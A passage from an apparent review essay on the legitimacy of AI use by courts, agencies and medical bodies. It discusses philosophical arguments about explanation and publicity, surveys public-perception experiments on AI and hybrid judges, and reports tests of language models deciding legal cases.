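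Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy supports a more specific test. He argues that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests, so they need to see that public institutions treat them as equals. Courts and agencies get most of their authority from carrying out a democratic legislature's decisions. Their own decisions should therefore meet three conditions: they serve the legislature's aims, they rest on reasons that connect those aims to the case, and the people affected and other interested parties can find out those reasons.

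An accurate system can fail any of these. A program that predicts reoffending very well does not serve the lawmaker's aims if the statute tells judges to punish people for what they have done. If an agency stops a woman's benefits because she resembles people who committed fraud, its reason does not concern her own conduct, even if she did commit fraud. And if the agency has a sound reason but does not disclose it, she cannot check that the agency followed the law.

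The test would be too strict if it applied to every step of every decision. People rarely ask how a police officer recognised a face or how a camera read a number plate. It seems enough that the institution gives public reasons for using the tool, and that anyone who contests the result can appeal to people who give their own reasons. Those people would have to decide the appeal without relying on the same kind of opaque system.

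### Explanations that leave people dependent

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation of decisions made about them, because they cannot stand up for their own interests without one. Her argument concerns the individual, whereas Lazar thinks explanations are owed mainly to the community. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks what kind of explanation would give people more power, and finds problems with the two kinds that governments and computer scientists favour.

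A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a result. An immigration system might inform an applicant that she would have received a residence permit if she had more money in the bank. This is easy to understand and gives her something to do. But she has to take the advice on trust, because the explanation does not show how the system works or why it gave that advice rather than some other. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that tells parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want their child back. The parents would feel they had to obey, whether or not the advice made sense to them. The advice would give them a way to reach their goal, but it would also give the state more control over how they live.

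The alternative is to publish technical details. Because a complex model is hard to read directly, engineers often build a simpler model that imitates it and explain that one. They have to choose what the simpler model leaves out, and few laypeople can judge those choices. Citizens and officials therefore need experts to interpret the results for them, who often work for the companies that built the system.

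Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to children referred to a Pennsylvania county's welfare service. The county published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which staff had reduced by mistrusting the tool. Another critic argued that it discriminated against the poor. The dispute stayed among academics. According to Pamuk, nobody publicly justified the trade-offs behind the tool to the families it affected.

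She proposes a system-level justification, in which officials defend the system's aims, how its builders trained it, which errors they chose to risk, and who gains or loses from it. She applies this to a US policy, announced in 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoking their visas. It would be useful to know how the designers defined "terrorist", whether the system treats nationalities differently, and how many innocent students the government would expel to catch one real sympathiser. A list of suspicious phrases would be less useful, and would tell students what to avoid writing and discourage them from speaking freely.

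Pamuk thinks Lazar's standards are too easy to meet. When the pandemic cancelled school-leaving exams in the United Kingdom, the government used an algorithm to assign grades, and good students at large state schools lost the most. By Pamuk's account, the algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, yet the public rejected it as unfair. Lazar can reply that the grading could have been legitimate in his sense and still unjust, because he treats good ends and proper procedure as separate requirements. Pamuk's proposal is also incomplete, because a public defence of the error rate will not help a student whose visa the government wrongly revoked to contest her own case. She also needs Vredenburgh's kind of explanation.

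Officials cannot give either kind if they do not understand the system themselves. Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, though AI sometimes makes this harder. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for instance, civil servants reviewed fraud warnings without any information about what had caused them.

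The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) that AI systems wear away expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another. In their view, as Hendrix summarises it in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026), the damage comes from the design of the systems and does not depend on anyone misusing them. This argument is partly a prediction, and it seems too sweeping for a judge who uses AI to find precedents and then reads them. But a comparison of accuracy would miss the harm they describe, because a court could make better decisions every year while its judges slowly lost the ability to notice when the system was wrong.

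### Opaque judges and hidden injustice

Many of these arguments seem to hold AI to a higher standard than people, who are also opaque and whose written reasons may be rationalisations. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses this objection as the "universal inscrutability argument", which concludes that the law should demand no more explanation from AI than from people. Critics answer that the argument overlooks the reasons that motivate and justify a decision. In a conversation for *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cox, 2026), the legal scholar Courtney Cox adds that judges also struggle to explain themselves when they are unsure what they ought to do.

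Lazar replies that the explanations he wants do not require access to anyone's mind. An institution can show what evidence it used, what rules it followed, what rationale it gave and whether it treated similar cases alike. This seems right. If so, being opaque does not disqualify neural networks any more than it disqualifies human decision-makers, but an institution also cannot use the opacity of human minds to excuse a missing record. The trial judge in Esquel, for example, could easily have recorded what he asked the chatbot to do.

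Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues against Danaher that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to further wrongs, by causing those who govern to breach their obligations or violate the public's rights. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the same way, so critics of full rule by algorithm need a new argument. That conclusion matters less for the institutions considered here, because judges and regulators still have their obligations when they use AI, and opacity can cause them to breach those obligations. By this test, a court wrongs someone if it cannot explain a sentence, but not if it cannot explain its spam filter.

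People may be unable to tell whether an institution is legitimate. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, describes a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college. His tutors mark him more harshly and his classmates exclude him. He drops out, and everyone, perhaps including the student, concludes that he lacked ability. The college has treated him unjustly, but the dean cannot see it. Injustice can destroy legitimacy, so if ordinary people cannot always detect injustice, they cannot always detect a loss of legitimacy either.

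Lazar could accept this, because he holds that people must be able to recognise legitimate power, which does not imply that they can recognise every case of illegitimate power. But the example is still a problem for his view. If the dean would have seen nothing wrong whether or not the college was fair, then seeing nothing wrong gives him little reason to think it is fair. The same applies to citizens who inspect an AI system and find no problem, unless their inspection would have revealed one. Brinkmann's argument therefore weakens the case for making publicity a strict condition of legitimacy, but it also gives institutions a reason to look harder for injustice. Some injustices become visible only in statistics on many cases, and an institution can run thousands of test cases through software much more easily than through a panel of judges.

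### Publishing the design, or judging the opinion

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, think that opaque systems can satisfy a suitable form of publicity. They say an institution should publish what a system is for, how well it achieves that goal and the evidence for this. In their view, if the goal is justified, the system achieves it well enough and the institution uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They draw on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes its results fair.

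Suppose that a benefits agency publishes all this about a program that detects fraud, and that 95% of the people the program flags have committed fraud. Out of 1,000 people who lose their benefits, 50 are innocent. On this view the agency's decisions against those 50 are justified, much as a conviction after a fair trial may be justified even if the jury was wrong. But a fair trial gives the accused a chance to present evidence that the prosecution lacked, and publishing an error rate does not. The comparison is therefore reasonable only if the agency also offers the people it flags a proper hearing before it stops their benefits.

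In the 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots*, law professor Eugene Volokh proposes evaluating an AI judge by whether its written opinions persuade. Experts would compare its opinions with those of human judges without knowing which were which. If the AI did at least as well as the average judge, Volokh argues, there would be no good reason to reject it for reaching its conclusions differently. This test has an advantage over asking whether the AI "understands" law, because people can carry it out. It also provides a measure of quality for contested legal questions.

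Yet an opinion can be persuasive and wrong about the facts. Evaluators who read only the Esquel judgment could not have noticed its false statement about the camera footage. To catch such errors in Volokh's test, they would need the whole trial record and enough time to study it. Even then, the test would show only how good the opinions are on average, and a defendant is entitled to a sound opinion in her own case.

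Some critics would reject an AI judge even if its decisions were accurate. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls accuracy, transparency and accountability the "easy" problems, because people can at least imagine solving them. The hard problem is whether AI's output would be law in the full sense even if AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, considers a case that should favour AI, in which two parties to a construction dispute agree to let an autonomous system settle it. Meliniotis argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment, and doubts that an algorithm's decision could justify enforcement by the state.

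Consent seems to answer part of Estlund's challenge, since the two companies have chosen their boss. Consent is a much less convincing answer when one side has little choice. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that courts should not let vulnerable people trade away basic procedural rights for automated justice, even if someone calculates they would be better off.

### Courts, regulators, medical bodies and journals

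Lazar distinguishes between power that institutions exercise in the community's name, on its behalf, and merely by its leave. The requirements are strictest for power exercised in its name and weakest for power exercised by its leave, where his procedural standards may not apply.

Courts act in the community's name and can imprison people. They also lack the three features that make opacity tolerable in medicine. The defendant and the prosecution want different things, the defendant cannot go elsewhere, and often no later event shows whether a ruling was right. An AI system's accuracy therefore cannot replace reasons that a judge understands and an appeal court can test. Using AI to find precedents causes little difficulty, because the judge can read the precedents and rely on them instead of on the AI.

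Regulators also have coercive power, but they can use an opaque system without basing penalties on its output. If software picks a factory for inspection and the inspector finds a leaking tank, the regulator can cite the leak as its reason for the fine. It still owes the public an account of how it distributes inspections, and Pamuk's system-level justification is well suited to that. If the software's prediction is itself the ground for a fine or a ban, the regulator is in the same position as a court. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for any task where the agency has no workable way to tell whether the model's output is accurate and reliable.

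Among medical bodies, a board that takes away a doctor's licence resembles a court. A tumour board, which recommends a treatment that the patient can refuse, has the best claim to use an accurate but opaque system, but it still has some duty to explain. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, opens with a passage from Plato whose speaker thinks a doctor who both persuades and cures patients is far better than one who only cures them. A patient who must choose between surgery and radiotherapy needs to know what each would mean for her life, and she cannot learn that from a survival estimate. Guideline panels are harder to classify, because their recommendations are advice to doctors but may determine what insurers pay for.

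Peer review is the least coercive of these institutions. A journal's authority depends on the scientific community's acceptance, and nobody has to believe what it prints. Readers mainly want to know whether a finding is sound, so the reviewers' track record matters much more than it would in a criminal court. A published paper also includes its methods and evidence, so other scientists can criticise them whether a person or an AI reviewed the paper. A journal does have power over authors, whose careers depend on its decisions. An author who gets an unexplained rejection can currently try another journal with different reviewers, but would lose most of that protection if the other journals relied on the same AI model.

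## Survey experiments: how the public judges decisions made with AI

Philosophical argument can show whether an institution deserves acceptance. To learn whether people actually accept it, researchers mostly run vignette experiments. Each participant reads a short account of a decision and rates how fair or legitimate it was. The accounts are identical except for one detail, such as whether a judge or a computer program decided the case. Researchers assign the accounts at random, so the groups differ only by chance in age, politics or opinion of the courts. If one group's ratings are clearly lower, the altered detail is the likely cause.

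Participants usually rate procedural justice, meaning how fairly the decision was reached, regardless of who won. Researchers care about it because it affects whether people obey the law. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia used this method in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) and found that people think a machine handles a case less fairly than a human judge does. They call this difference the human-AI fairness gap. On a seven-point scale, human judges scored 4.4 on average and AI judges slightly under 4, according to Innovation Origins, a technology news site. The gap is modest, and even the human judges scored only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4.

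Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of that research, describes people who thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly than a human. For tasks that seemed to need human skills, they preferred a human because they believed that algorithms lack intuition. Other participants saw no overall difference in fairness between algorithms and humans in media, health or court decisions, but thought the algorithm fairer when a health or court decision would have a large impact. Much seems to depend on the task and on who would otherwise do it, rather than on a simple dislike of machines.

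### Adding a human to the procedure

Few courts propose to do without judges, so a hybrid procedure is the more practical comparison. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested such a procedure in two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), a notice for a seminar on the research.

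Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. The hybrid procedure removed the gap completely, whether the review was brief or thorough. A sample this large would probably have revealed even a fairly small remaining difference.

Human review closed the whole gap among White participants and among conservatives, but only part of it among Black liberals. The researchers' account of race changed as they collected more data. An earlier version, announced as a talk by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), had one experiment and about 4,800 observations. In that version, Black participants also thought robot courts less fair than human ones, but by a smaller margin than White participants did. By the seminar notice of March 2026, the researchers had two experiments and instead emphasised that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White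 participants did. Both results would make sense if Black participants had less confidence in human judges, because removing or restoring the judge would then change their view of a court's fairness less. This is only a guess, but it fits a long record of Black Americans reporting lower trust in the courts.

Chen and colleagues warn that their main result, though partly good news, also raises the risk of human-washing, in which nominal human review makes a flawed automated process look acceptable. Suppose two courts use the same program, which exaggerates how dangerous some defendants are. The judge in the first court reads the file and departs from the program's advice when the file does not support it, while the judge in the second glances at the recommendation and signs. If the public rates the two courts alike, the second gets the same acceptance for much less work and has little reason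 to change, even though the defendants it wrongly jails have a valid complaint.

Participants in these experiments rated the procedure as fair even though the vignette told them how brief the review was, so telling people this may not make them more critical. In a real court, people would seldom know how brief the review was. Participants may also have been right not to worry, if even a quick look by a judge catches the worst errors. Only controlled tests of human review can show whether it does.

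People sometimes care how much the human does. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had participants rate the fairness of procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and matching refugees to places. Participants rated the procedure fairest when the algorithm only gave the official extra information, and least fair when it was fully automated. A procedure in which the official mostly relied on the algorithm's assessment tied with one in which a human worked alone, which leaves plenty of room for human-washing.

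### When a judge's use of AI still lowers ratings

Other researchers have found that people rate a judge lower for consulting AI. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 Americans through an online panel, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied entirely on expertise, entirely on an AI tool, or on both. Participants answered questions about legitimacy and procedural justice on five-point scales. They also chose words from a list to describe the judge, who gained a point for each positive word and lost one for each negative word.

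| Average rating | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only | Share of the gap closed by adding expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 56% |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 | 61% |
| Words chosen (positive minus negative) | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 | 72% |

The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how much of the penalty for relying only on AI disappeared for the hybrid judge. Some penalty remained on every measure, though for legitimacy it was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average). Relying only on AI lowered ratings of legitimacy by about two fifths of a standard deviation, but ratings of the choice of words by more than one.

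The results on these measures probably differ because most items on the legitimacy scale concern judges in general, for example whether they are "fair and impartial", while the words describe the judge in the story. Someone can think badly of one judge without changing their mind about the judiciary. This is reassuring for courts in the short run, though it does not show what would happen if people kept hearing about such judges.

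Wording may partly explain why human involvement closed the whole gap for Chen and colleagues but not for Fine and colleagues. A judge who "fully relies on their expertise" sounds better than a judge who is merely human, and a judge who consults a tool but "also takes into account" expertise sounds a little worse. Participants rated the decision lowest when the judge relied fully on AI, even though a human still formally made it. Apparently, having a human formally decide is not enough once people learn that the human added nothing, though calling the same conduct a "brief review" may be enough to win them back.

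In a smaller experiment reported in 2026, 264 online participants thought AI judges less fair than human ones, both in their procedure and in how they treated people, and saw hybrid decisions much as they saw human ones. With roughly 88 people in each of three groups, the experiment would more often than not have missed a penalty as small as the one Fine and colleagues found. It therefore adds to the evidence against full automation but offers only weak support for the more favourable result on hybrids.

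Fine and colleagues also interpret their results as showing that Black participants are more open to AI in court, but the evidence for this is weak. Black participants gave higher ratings for legitimacy and procedural justice, but those ratings were averaged over all three kinds of judge, including one who used no AI. If Black participants were more open to AI, they should have penalized judges less for using it, but the penalty for legitimacy did not differ significantly by race. For procedural justice, the pattern depended on whether the decision concerned bail or a sentence. The racial difference in trust was clearer. Participants who believed that judges trust AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants than among White ones. However, this is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may assume that judges do too.

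### What the AI does for the judge

A British experiment suggests that people may object to AI even when a human makes the decision. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the charitable Nuffield Foundation, describes two experiments by Joe Tomlinson and colleagues on the tribunal that hears appeals over welfare benefits. In the first, 1,186 people read about an appeal in which the judge either worked as usual or used an AI summary of the case documents. Without AI, 57.9% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 21.7% when the judge used the summary. The share who strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision fell from 33.3% to 7.5%.

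In the second experiment, 1,242 people read about AI that recorded and summarised the hearing. Agreement that the process was fair fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and agreement that the judge could make an informed decision fell from 30.4% to 19.0%. The groups that read about the usual process in the two experiments gave very different answers on fairness, so the larger drop in the first experiment is weak evidence of a larger effect. Still, AI lowered every rating the researchers collected. Many respondents saw the tools as shortcuts that a judge should not take, and some suspected the government of using them to manipulate results.

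This AI only wrote a summary. On the scale of reliance from search help to decision, that ranks well below the recommendations that Chen and colleagues' participants accepted. Perhaps people care less about how close the AI's work is to the verdict than about which of the judge's duties it takes over. Someone appealing against the loss of a benefit expects the judge to read her papers. A judge can read them and also look at a recommendation, but relying on a summary suggests that the judge has not read them.

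Research in Kenya fits this explanation. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,246 people, a sample representative of the country by age, gender and region. Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases and have shown interest in new technology. In one story, a rule meant to prevent injuries to shoppers makes it an offence to ride a bodaboda, a motorcycle or bicycle taxi, in a shopping mall. A man named Martin sees a violent attack inside a mall and rides in to stop it. The court decides whether he broke the rule, "guided by legal research" from either a legal researcher or a special computer program.

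Each participant read four such stories and rated the legitimacy of the court's decision on a five-point scale. Decisions guided by a human researcher averaged 3.51, and those guided by the program averaged 3.49. The experimenters calculated that the data were about 25 times more probable if the kind of assistant made no difference than if it did. The verdict itself mattered more. Decisions that followed a rule's purpose averaged 3.59, and those that followed its wording averaged 3.40. In one of the four stories, about a person sleeping in a train station, decisions guided by the program were rated slightly less legitimate than those guided by a human.

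The result is narrower than the paper's title. The program replaced an assistant, so the judge did not do the research in either version, whereas the British participants compared AI with a judge who did the reading. The vignette also did not use the words "artificial intelligence" or mention that such programs sometimes invent cases. Sargeant adds that Kenyans and Britons may differ in how much they already trust their institutions.

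People in Lithuania made a similar distinction when asked directly. In 2021, 269 people, more than half of whom had some experience of court, chose the level of automation they thought most likely to produce a fair verdict at each of four stages. For gathering information, 40% chose an intermediate level. For analysing the information, choosing a decision and carrying it out, only 17% to 21% did, and most of the others wanted less automation. Lawyers were especially wary of automating the last stage, which includes writing up the verdict. The respondents were volunteers rather than a representative sample of the country, and they answered before chatbots became common. The comparison with the British answers is also inexact, because summarising case documents could count as either gathering information or analysing it.

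The type of decision also matters. Fine and colleagues' participants chose harsher words for a judge who relied on AI in sentencing than for one who relied on it in setting bail. In Seabrooke and colleagues' survey of 105 British participants, 58% were willing to ask a language model for legal advice about a tenancy problem, but only 39% about a divorce and 25% about a civil dispute. The survey concerned advice, not judgment, and Sargeant notes that the pattern could reflect how serious people think each problem is, or only how likely they think they are to have it.

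### Which humans people have in mind

People who rate an AI judge also compare it with the human judges they imagine. Ludwig and colleagues, whose work Sargeant reviews, tested this in Germany with 298 members of the public and 267 judges from Bavarian regional courts. Some participants first read about unequal sentencing, which made members of the public more willing to accept AI in sentencing decisions. It had no such effect on the judges, perhaps because they already knew about the inequality. The judges were also much more sceptical of AI throughout.

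*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a similar pattern in policing, where people's views of automated and human decisions depended on whether the police represented their social group. If this pattern holds, support for AI in a court could rise because the court itself had become worse, so the rise would be poor evidence that the AI deserves support.

Volokh, whose blind test for AI judges compared written opinions, expects dissatisfaction with human courts to win people over. *Kenya Survey*, his post on the Kenyan results for The Volokh Conspiracy blog, argues that many people already see the legal system as slow, expensive and biased towards the rich, and that an AI judge does not socialise with the other side's lawyer or need to win an election. He also accepts that if the public does not regard a kind of judging as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject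 it, even if the public is being irrational. Most philosophers would not go that far, but the argument has some force for courts, which depend on people obeying rulings they dislike.

### Agencies, health and social care

Outside the courts, people again object most to full automation. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, participants rated it the least fair option across policing, school admissions and refugee matching combined. Their beliefs about the machine's accuracy did not explain this low rating, but they did help explain the high ratings for officials who used its predictions with care. An agency that publishes a better error rate may therefore gain approval for a hybrid procedure, but it may not make people comfortable with leaving humans out.

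Participants seem to agree with Lazar and Danaher that accuracy is not enough to make a decision legitimate. Their agreement cannot settle the philosophical dispute, but it suggests that a government that defended its use of AI on accuracy alone would have trouble persuading its citizens.

Meers and colleagues asked people in the UK about notes of social workers' meetings taken by hand, by AI alone, or by AI with human review. According to Sargeant, people rated the unreviewed AI notes lower on every aspect of procedural fairness, but trusted the reviewed notes about as much as handwritten ones. The researchers also sorted respondents into enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists and resisters. This matters because average ratings can hide a committed minority, and public bodies have to serve resisters as well.

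For health decisions, the older research in the 2021 review found no overall gap in fairness ratings between algorithms and humans, and sometimes an advantage for the algorithm. These results are more favourable to algorithms than most of the court research, which fits Lazar's treatment of medicine as a special case. But people were rating the fairness of a decision. Patients may care more about whether their own doctor is competent and attentive, and ratings of those qualities could show a different pattern.

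### Hearings, reasons, disclosure and appeal

If people object to the procedure, an institution can try to improve it. In 2022, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested two improvements, giving the parties a hearing before the AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret. Both reduced the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. Innovation Origins reports that people thought an AI judge who offered a hearing and an interpretable decision was as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

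The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it sets the best version of the AI against the worst version of a human judge. A human judge who held a hearing and explained the decision could still do better. The result still matters where the realistic alternative is poor, since a claimant whose only other choice is a hurried official who gives no reasons might reasonably prefer the AI. But a hearing is valuable partly because what the claimant says may change the decision. The experiment cannot show that participants checked for this, so they may have given the AI credit for only appearing to hold a hearing.

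Henning and Langenbach (2026), in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, gave people automated administrative decisions with different forms of reasons, and report that providing reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. Their finding supports the old legal duty to give reasons, but a reader can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible without being able to tell whether it is true. Lack and colleagues noted that even random explanations can raise trust, so an agency could use false reasons to make its decisions seem fairer than they are.

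Institutions that are honest about using AI may make people less willing to follow its advice. Schneiders and colleagues gave British participants legal advice written by a lawyer or by a language model, in three experiments with 288 people in total. In Sargeant's account, participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, but this preference disappeared when participants knew the source. Participants could tell the two kinds of text apart only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preference for the model's advice when its source was unknown may have come from a confident tone rather than better law.

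Labels can also affect professionals. Harašta and colleagues showed 75 Czech lawyers and law students documents written by humans, and told some participants that AI had written them. Participants preferred the documents they believed a human had drafted. The labels were assigned without regard to the true author, so the preference could not have come from a difference in quality.

The court vignettes are also disclosure experiments, because every participant who rated a judge with an AI tool had just learned about the tool. The British tribunal experiments measured the effect of an AI summary that people know about. A tribunal that used one without saying so would lose nothing until someone found out, as the appeal judges in Esquel did from one stray line. This gives institutions a reason to keep quiet, and public opinion alone will not correct that. Requiring every court to disclose its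 use of AI would at least protect the honest ones.

There is less experimental evidence on a right of appeal. The closest evidence in the 2021 review is that an algorithmic procedure seemed fairer when it gave people outcome control, the ability to influence or change the result. An appeal gives people a weaker form of this control, because someone else decides whether to change the result. It would also matter whether the appeal judge consults the same program, but nobody knows whether people rating a vignette would notice.

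The same review describes another experiment in which human oversight improved ratings of an algorithm's decisions but left them below those of a human alone. Human oversight usually helps, and in some settings it seems to close the gap completely, as it did in the largest experiments. This experiment and the work of Fine and colleagues make that result look less like a general rule.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

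None of these participants had a case before the court. A person who rates a bail decision in a survey is not affected by it and usually does not learn whether it was correct. Litigants may care more about winning, or about having a person listen to them. Some people may also object to AI because of the results they expect from it, as Engel's tax experiment suggested. Sargeant argues that attitudes to a hypothetical case cannot establish how people will feel or behave in a real one.

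*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) used real money in a laboratory public good game, in which players decide how much to put into a common fund and face punishment if they contribute too little. The punisher could be a human or an algorithm. Average contributions were about 166, 159 and 160 in the game's three versions, differences small enough to be due to chance. People can therefore have views about who should punish them without behaving very differently. However, losing a few euros is much less serious than going to prison, and the threat of losing money may be enough to keep players contributing, whoever imposes it.

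Professionals' stated trust in algorithms can also differ from their behaviour. In three survey experiments, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues compared the stated and behavioural trust of police and legal professionals, who expressed scepticism about algorithms but were still willing to use them. Likewise, a member of the public who rates an AI-assisted court at 3.2 instead of 3.3 may be just as prompt in paying a fine.

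A single rating also cannot show how opinions change with experience. Volokh notes that life insurance and in vitro fertilisation shocked people at first and later became ordinary. Familiarity can increase trust even in a tool that makes mistakes. Margaret Hagan asked 15 American adults, who were fairly comfortable with technology, to use Google's chatbot Bard to deal with a fictional eviction notice. They did not notice that it had invented legal cases and referred them to organisations in the wrong jurisdiction, and their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6. A scandal could lower trust just as quickly.

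Better evidence would come from people whose cases an institution has handled with AI, but hardly anyone has collected it. For the Nuffield Foundation review, published in July 2026, Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or development in British administrative, civil and family justice. Only a small minority had a public evaluation. Evaluators mostly measured time saved and staff satisfaction, and seldom fairness, legitimacy or what the process was like for the people in it. Sargeant found no study of how people were affected when an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases in a UK justice setting. No evaluation of a tool in use examined whether human oversight worked, although official guidance treats it as the main safeguard.

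The Home Office's evaluation of two AI tools for asylum cases did not report how applicants experienced the process. One tool uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other searches and summarises information about applicants' home countries. A human makes every decision. The department's researchers compared teams that used the tools with teams that did not, and about 9% of cases involved inaccurate output. The trial had too few cases to show whether errors were more common for some nationalities or languages. The Home Office planned to introduce both tools fully in January 2026.

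## Controlled tests: AI alone, experts alone, and experts advised by AI

People accept a decision more readily when a human has reviewed the AI's recommendation, but surveys cannot establish whether the review improves the decision. To test this, researchers compare the accuracy of an AI system alone, experts alone, and experts who have seen the AI's advice. Comparing experts with and without the advice shows whether it makes them more accurate. If experts with the advice are less accurate than the AI alone, their review reduces the accuracy of the institution's decisions.

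### Language models deciding legal cases

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided a war crimes appeal. Spamann and Klöhn adapted the case of Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces that committed atrocities. The question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Half the judges received an earlier ruling that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, and half received a ruling that did not. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's character, so some judges read that he was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, and others read that he had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. They later gave the same case to 91 students.

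Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, running each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The model read the briefs and the agreed facts in full, but the trial judgment and the earlier ruling were too long for it, so it read summaries of those. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that the paper reports.

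| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling favours the conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Earlier ruling favours reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The model and the students responded to precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. The groups differed most when precedent favoured upholding a sympathetic defendant's conviction, which GPT-4o did every time and the judges did 40% of the time. The judges upheld more convictions when precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured upholding them, though with so few judges this may be chance. The earlier ruling was persuasive but not binding, so the judges were free to depart from it.

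*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) replaced GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal with a newer model, GPT-5, and a more typical case, a car accident. Klerman and Spamann had already given this case to 61 federal judges. A badly injured passenger sues the driver, and the judge must choose which state's law governs her damages. Under Nebraska law she receives $750,000, but Kansas law caps the award at $250,000. A court in Wyoming follows a fixed rule, applying the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota applies a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where the passenger and driver lived.

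GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 52% of cases. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party. The judges seemed to dislike the cap, since only 31% of them applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases.

Posner and Saran doubt that all these departures were mistakes, because South Dakota's standard lets a judge weigh other connections between the accident and each state. That doesn't explain the departures from Wyoming's rule, which gives judges no such freedom. The paper's regression implies that judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45% of the time. Even on the clearest question, nearly a quarter of the judges' answers were legally wrong. They had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so judges probably do better in real courts. Results also varied widely between AI models. Google's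 Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while the older GPT-4.1 followed the law only half the time.

Posner and Saran think that whether GPT-5 was the better judge depends on what judging is for. Formalists hold that a judge should apply the law as it stands, and by that standard GPT-5 did much better than the judges. Legal realists observe that judges also consider morality and consequences, and many think this protects people from rules that would produce bad results. Realists could point out that the judges took part in 2017 and 2018, before the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019. A formalist could reply that the Kansas court rejected the cap openly and gave reasons that people could criticise. A judge who avoids the cap by misapplying a rule about accident locations does neither, which is hard to reconcile with the publicity requirement.

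In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must have been the worse judge because it decided cases as the students did, and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. This seems hasty. Judges surely know more than students about running a trial or assessing a witness, but long experience may also make them more willing to set the law aside, which may or may not be an improvement.

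Both experiments tested how well a model applies law to facts that someone else has established. Trials often depend on disputed facts, as the burglary trial in Esquel did, and these results offer little guidance on how a model would resolve them.

### Breast screening and the outcomes that follow

Medical researchers can compare AI's judgments with what later happens to patients. The best example is MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the programme, and Lund University notes that such specialists are in short supply. In the trial's AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model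 for screen-reading* explains.

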